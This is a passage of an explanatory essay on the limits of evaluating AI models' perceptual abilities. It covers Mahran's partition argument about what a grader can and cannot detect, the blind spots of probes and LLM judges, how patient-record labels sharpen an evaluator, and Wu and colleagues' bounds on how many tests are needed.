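|---|---|---|
| Equal to the doctor | {a, b}, {c, d} | Can pass |
| Also separates a from b | {a}, {b}, {c, d} | Can pass |
| Confuses a with c | {a, c}, {b}, {d} | Must fail on a or c |

Given b, the first model answers a, but the second might answer b. Both answers look like a healthy eye to the doctor, so the second model, though sharper, passes just as an equal would. The third model must give the same answer to a and c. That answer looks either healthy or diseased to the doctor, so it is wrong for one of the two, and the model fails once the doctor has tried both.

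#### The one-sided bound

The general argument has the same two halves. Write A(s) for the evaluator's group for an input s, and B(s) for the model's group. If each of the model's groups lies inside one of the evaluator's, then knowing B(s) is enough to work out A(s):

A(s) = h(B(s)) for some rule h

The model can therefore pass on every input by basing its reply on the evaluator's groups. This holds for any test the evaluator can grade, as long as each input has at least one acceptable reply.

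If one of the model's groups straddles two of the evaluator's, there are inputs s and t with

B(s) = B(t) but A(s) ≠ A(t)

The model gives the same reply to both. In the echo test, no single reply is acceptable for both, so the model fails on at least one.

A pass on every input therefore shows that the model separates at least what the evaluator separates, but puts no limit on what else the model separates. There are 15 ways to divide four photographs into groups, and a pass leaves four of those groupings possible, including the one in which the model tells all four photographs apart. Asking the model more or better questions cannot rule out any of these four groupings while the same doctor grades the answers. Mahran also proves that no other test the doctor can grade reveals more about what the model separates than the echo test does.

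A failure is informative only if the model was trying to pass and knew which inputs the evaluator treats as the same. A refusal, for example, doesn't show what the model can distinguish. Even a failure that meets both conditions doesn't show that the model is worse overall. The third model in the table confuses a with c, but it separates a from b, which the doctor can't do.

#### Why asking does not help

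An honest observer cannot find its own blind spot by examining inputs one at a time. Its report about an input is one of its replies, so it depends only on which group the input belongs to. If the doctor sees a and later b, the two reports are the same, and neither shows that a and b differ. Likewise, a model asked about its own limits can mention tasks it has failed, but not differences it has never detected.

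An observer who cannot tell two inputs apart can learn from another source that they differ. A network trained on patient records could tell men's retinas from women's, which is how eye doctors learned that they differ. An observer can also learn something from seeing two inputs side by side, though Mahran treats the pair as a third input.

#### What a probe can miss

The same limit applies to probes of a model's internal states. Suppose a model represents photograph a as (1, 0) and photograph b as (1, 5), and a probe uses only the first number. The probe returns 1 for both, although the model represents them differently. Different probe results for two inputs therefore prove that the model's internal states differ, but identical results don't prove that the states are the same.

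A probe can prove that something is absent only if it preserves all the information in the internal state it examines, and then only for that state. For example, in Sharma's age experiment, a small neural network could still detect age after simple probes no longer could.

#### When a second evaluator adds something

Two evaluators together separate any pair that either one separates, so a second evaluator adds something only if it separates a pair that the first confuses. A second or third doctor with the same training would leave the four photographs in the same two groups.

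Mahran gives an example with 20 worked solutions to maths problems. For each final digit from 0 to 9, there is one solution with valid reasoning and one with flawed reasoning. A judge who checks only the final digit can distinguish ten groups. Another who checks only the reasoning can distinguish two, which makes this judge look nearly useless, but together they separate all 20 solutions.

Evaluators who use AI models as judges should therefore be careful about counting votes. Running one judge several times can average out random errors, but it does not reveal a difference the judge misses every time. Mahran cites research showing that leading models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, so a panel of different models may add less than its size suggests.

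### Recorded labels as a sharper evaluator

A patient file can separate photographs that look the same to the doctor. In the example, the file divides the photographs into {a, c} for men and {b, d} for women. The file alone would be a poor evaluator of eye disease, but the doctor and the file together separate all four photographs. Of the 15 possible partitions, only the one that separates all four can now pass on every input.

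Mahran's theory allows for this because it includes looking something up as part of perception. An evaluator with access to the files is therefore a different and sharper observer than the same evaluator without them. This is why researchers could establish that networks identify sex from the retina, even though no doctor could check the answers by eye.

Recorded labels also remove one obstacle to elicitation. Greenblatt and colleagues warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model is more capable than the people who supply the examples. Nobody can demonstrate how to identify sex from a retina, but patient records give the correct answer for every patient. Other recorded labels help in the same way, but there are no such labels for AlphaZero's chess ideas.

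A record can still fail to distinguish an ability from a confounder. If one clinic photographed all the men and another photographed all the women, dividing the pictures by sex or by clinic would produce the same groups. No score on those pictures could show which difference the model detects. The evaluator would need new pictures, such as photographs of men taken at the second clinic.

### Where the theory does not fit

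The example of four photographs leaves out a serious difficulty. Everyone's retinal blood vessels branch differently, so an eye doctor can tell almost any two real photographs apart and already has a very fine partition. But the doctor does not know which of the visible differences go with sex. Under Mahran's definitions, this is a lack of competence, but the theory covers only discrimination.

The theory fits better if the "evaluator" is the grading procedure instead of the doctor's eyes. Mahran does this in the maths example, where the judge's instructions mention only the final digit. A form with boxes for "healthy" and "diseased" sorts cases into two groups, however well the doctor sees. The result is then true but less surprising, since one would not expect a form without a box for sex to show whether a model can identify it. The theory applies more naturally to signals too faint to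 notice, such as the pattern CycleGAN left in its maps, because people do see two different images as the same.

A model can also distinguish inputs without being able to do anything useful with the difference. A program that returns its input unchanged passes the echo test perfectly but can do nothing else. The theory counts lookup, and therefore memory, as perception, so it does not distinguish a model that recognises Dickens's style from one that has memorised his novels. When Mahran proves that a sharper model "can" pass a test, this means only that a suitable rule for replying exists, and the model may be unable to compute it. The theory is more useful for showing when a model must fail. If two inputs need different answers and the model cannot tell them apart, it will get at least one wrong.

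The theory is also all-or-nothing, while most of the abilities in the earlier sections are matters of degree. People who had learned Delavari's retinal features picked the man from a pair 66% of the time. It is hard to say whether such an observer "separates" men's retinas from women's. Mahran acknowledges that real perception is noisy and leaves open how the results would extend to it. Random replies are easier to handle. If a model cannot distinguish two inputs and gives the right reply for the first with probability q, the right reply for the second has a probability of at most 1 − q. The chance of passing both is then at most

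q(1 − q) ≤ ¼

and repeating the pair m times lowers the limit to ¼ to the power m.

Finally, the guarantee that a confused model will fail assumes that the evaluator tries every input. Suppose that a model confuses just two of 10,000 photographs and the evaluator tests 1,000 chosen at random. The chance that both are among them is

(1,000 × 999) / (10,000 × 9,999) ≈ 1%

so the model would almost certainly pass. Mahran does not estimate how many tests it takes to find such a pair.

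### How many tests are enough?

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) assumes that the evaluator can score every answer, which Mahran questions, and examines what a limited number of scores can prove. The answer depends on whether the claim is about an average or about every case.

#### Average performance

For an average over one known population, random sampling is enough. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, guarantees that the measured accuracy is within ε of the true one, except with probability δ, if the number of tests is at least

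n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Getting an estimate within five percentage points of the true value, with 95% confidence, takes 738 tests for any kind of model. With 50 patients, as in the wrist X-ray study, the same formula guarantees only that the estimate is within about 19 points.

If the evaluator wants to know the accuracy in each of m hospitals, the cost depends on how much their patients overlap. Wu and colleagues have the evaluator draw test cases from one shared pool and weight each result by how common such a case is in each hospital. The number of tests this requires grows in proportion to

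(1 + V) log(m/δ) / ε²

V measures how badly the best shared pool fits the hospital it suits least. If all the hospitals have the same mix of patients, V is 0. If ten hospitals have no kind of patient in common, 1 + V is 10, and sharing a pool saves nothing. Wu and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of natural methods, the number of tests must grow with V.

The guarantee covers only hospitals whose mix of patients the evaluator already knows, and many of the medical networks did worse at unfamiliar hospitals.

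#### Every single case

Some claims allow few or no exceptions, such as the claim that a program always adds correctly. Wu and colleagues prove that an evaluator who can only submit inputs and check answers cannot, in general, certify such claims without an impractical number of tests.

The proof compares two models. One is always right, and the other is wrong only on a single run of consecutive inputs at an unknown position. Suppose each input is a string of 40 binary digits, which allows about 1.1 trillion inputs, and the run contains 2,001 of them. After 137 million tests, the chance of having hit the run is still below one in four. If every answer so far was right, the evaluator has to give the same estimate of the number of errors for either model, and no estimate is within 1,000 of both 0 and 2,001.

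Knowing that the model is small does not help, because even a very simple program can fail on one run of inputs. But 2,001 errors in 1.1 trillion is about two per billion, so the evaluator can be confident that the model's average accuracy is excellent.

Wu and colleagues also describe an exception. A parity function determines whether the number of ones at certain positions in its input is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If an evaluator knows that a model computes some parity function, 20 random tests will detect a wrong one with a probability of more than 99.999%. This certainty depends on knowing the model's structure, and nobody knows a large language model's structure that well.

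#### What this means for a missing ability

An evaluator can certify a negative result about a particular prompt, for example that a model given that prompt identified sex from retinal images of a known population of patients no more than five points better than guessing. The claim that the model cannot identify sex from a retina is much stronger, because it covers every possible prompt. However many prompts fail, an untested one might still work.

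An evaluator can prove that a model cannot extract information from a channel in one case, when the information never reaches the model. If a caller mutes the microphone while typing, the call carries no sound from the keys, so no model listening to it can tell them apart by sound, however capable it is and however well anyone elicits its abilities.
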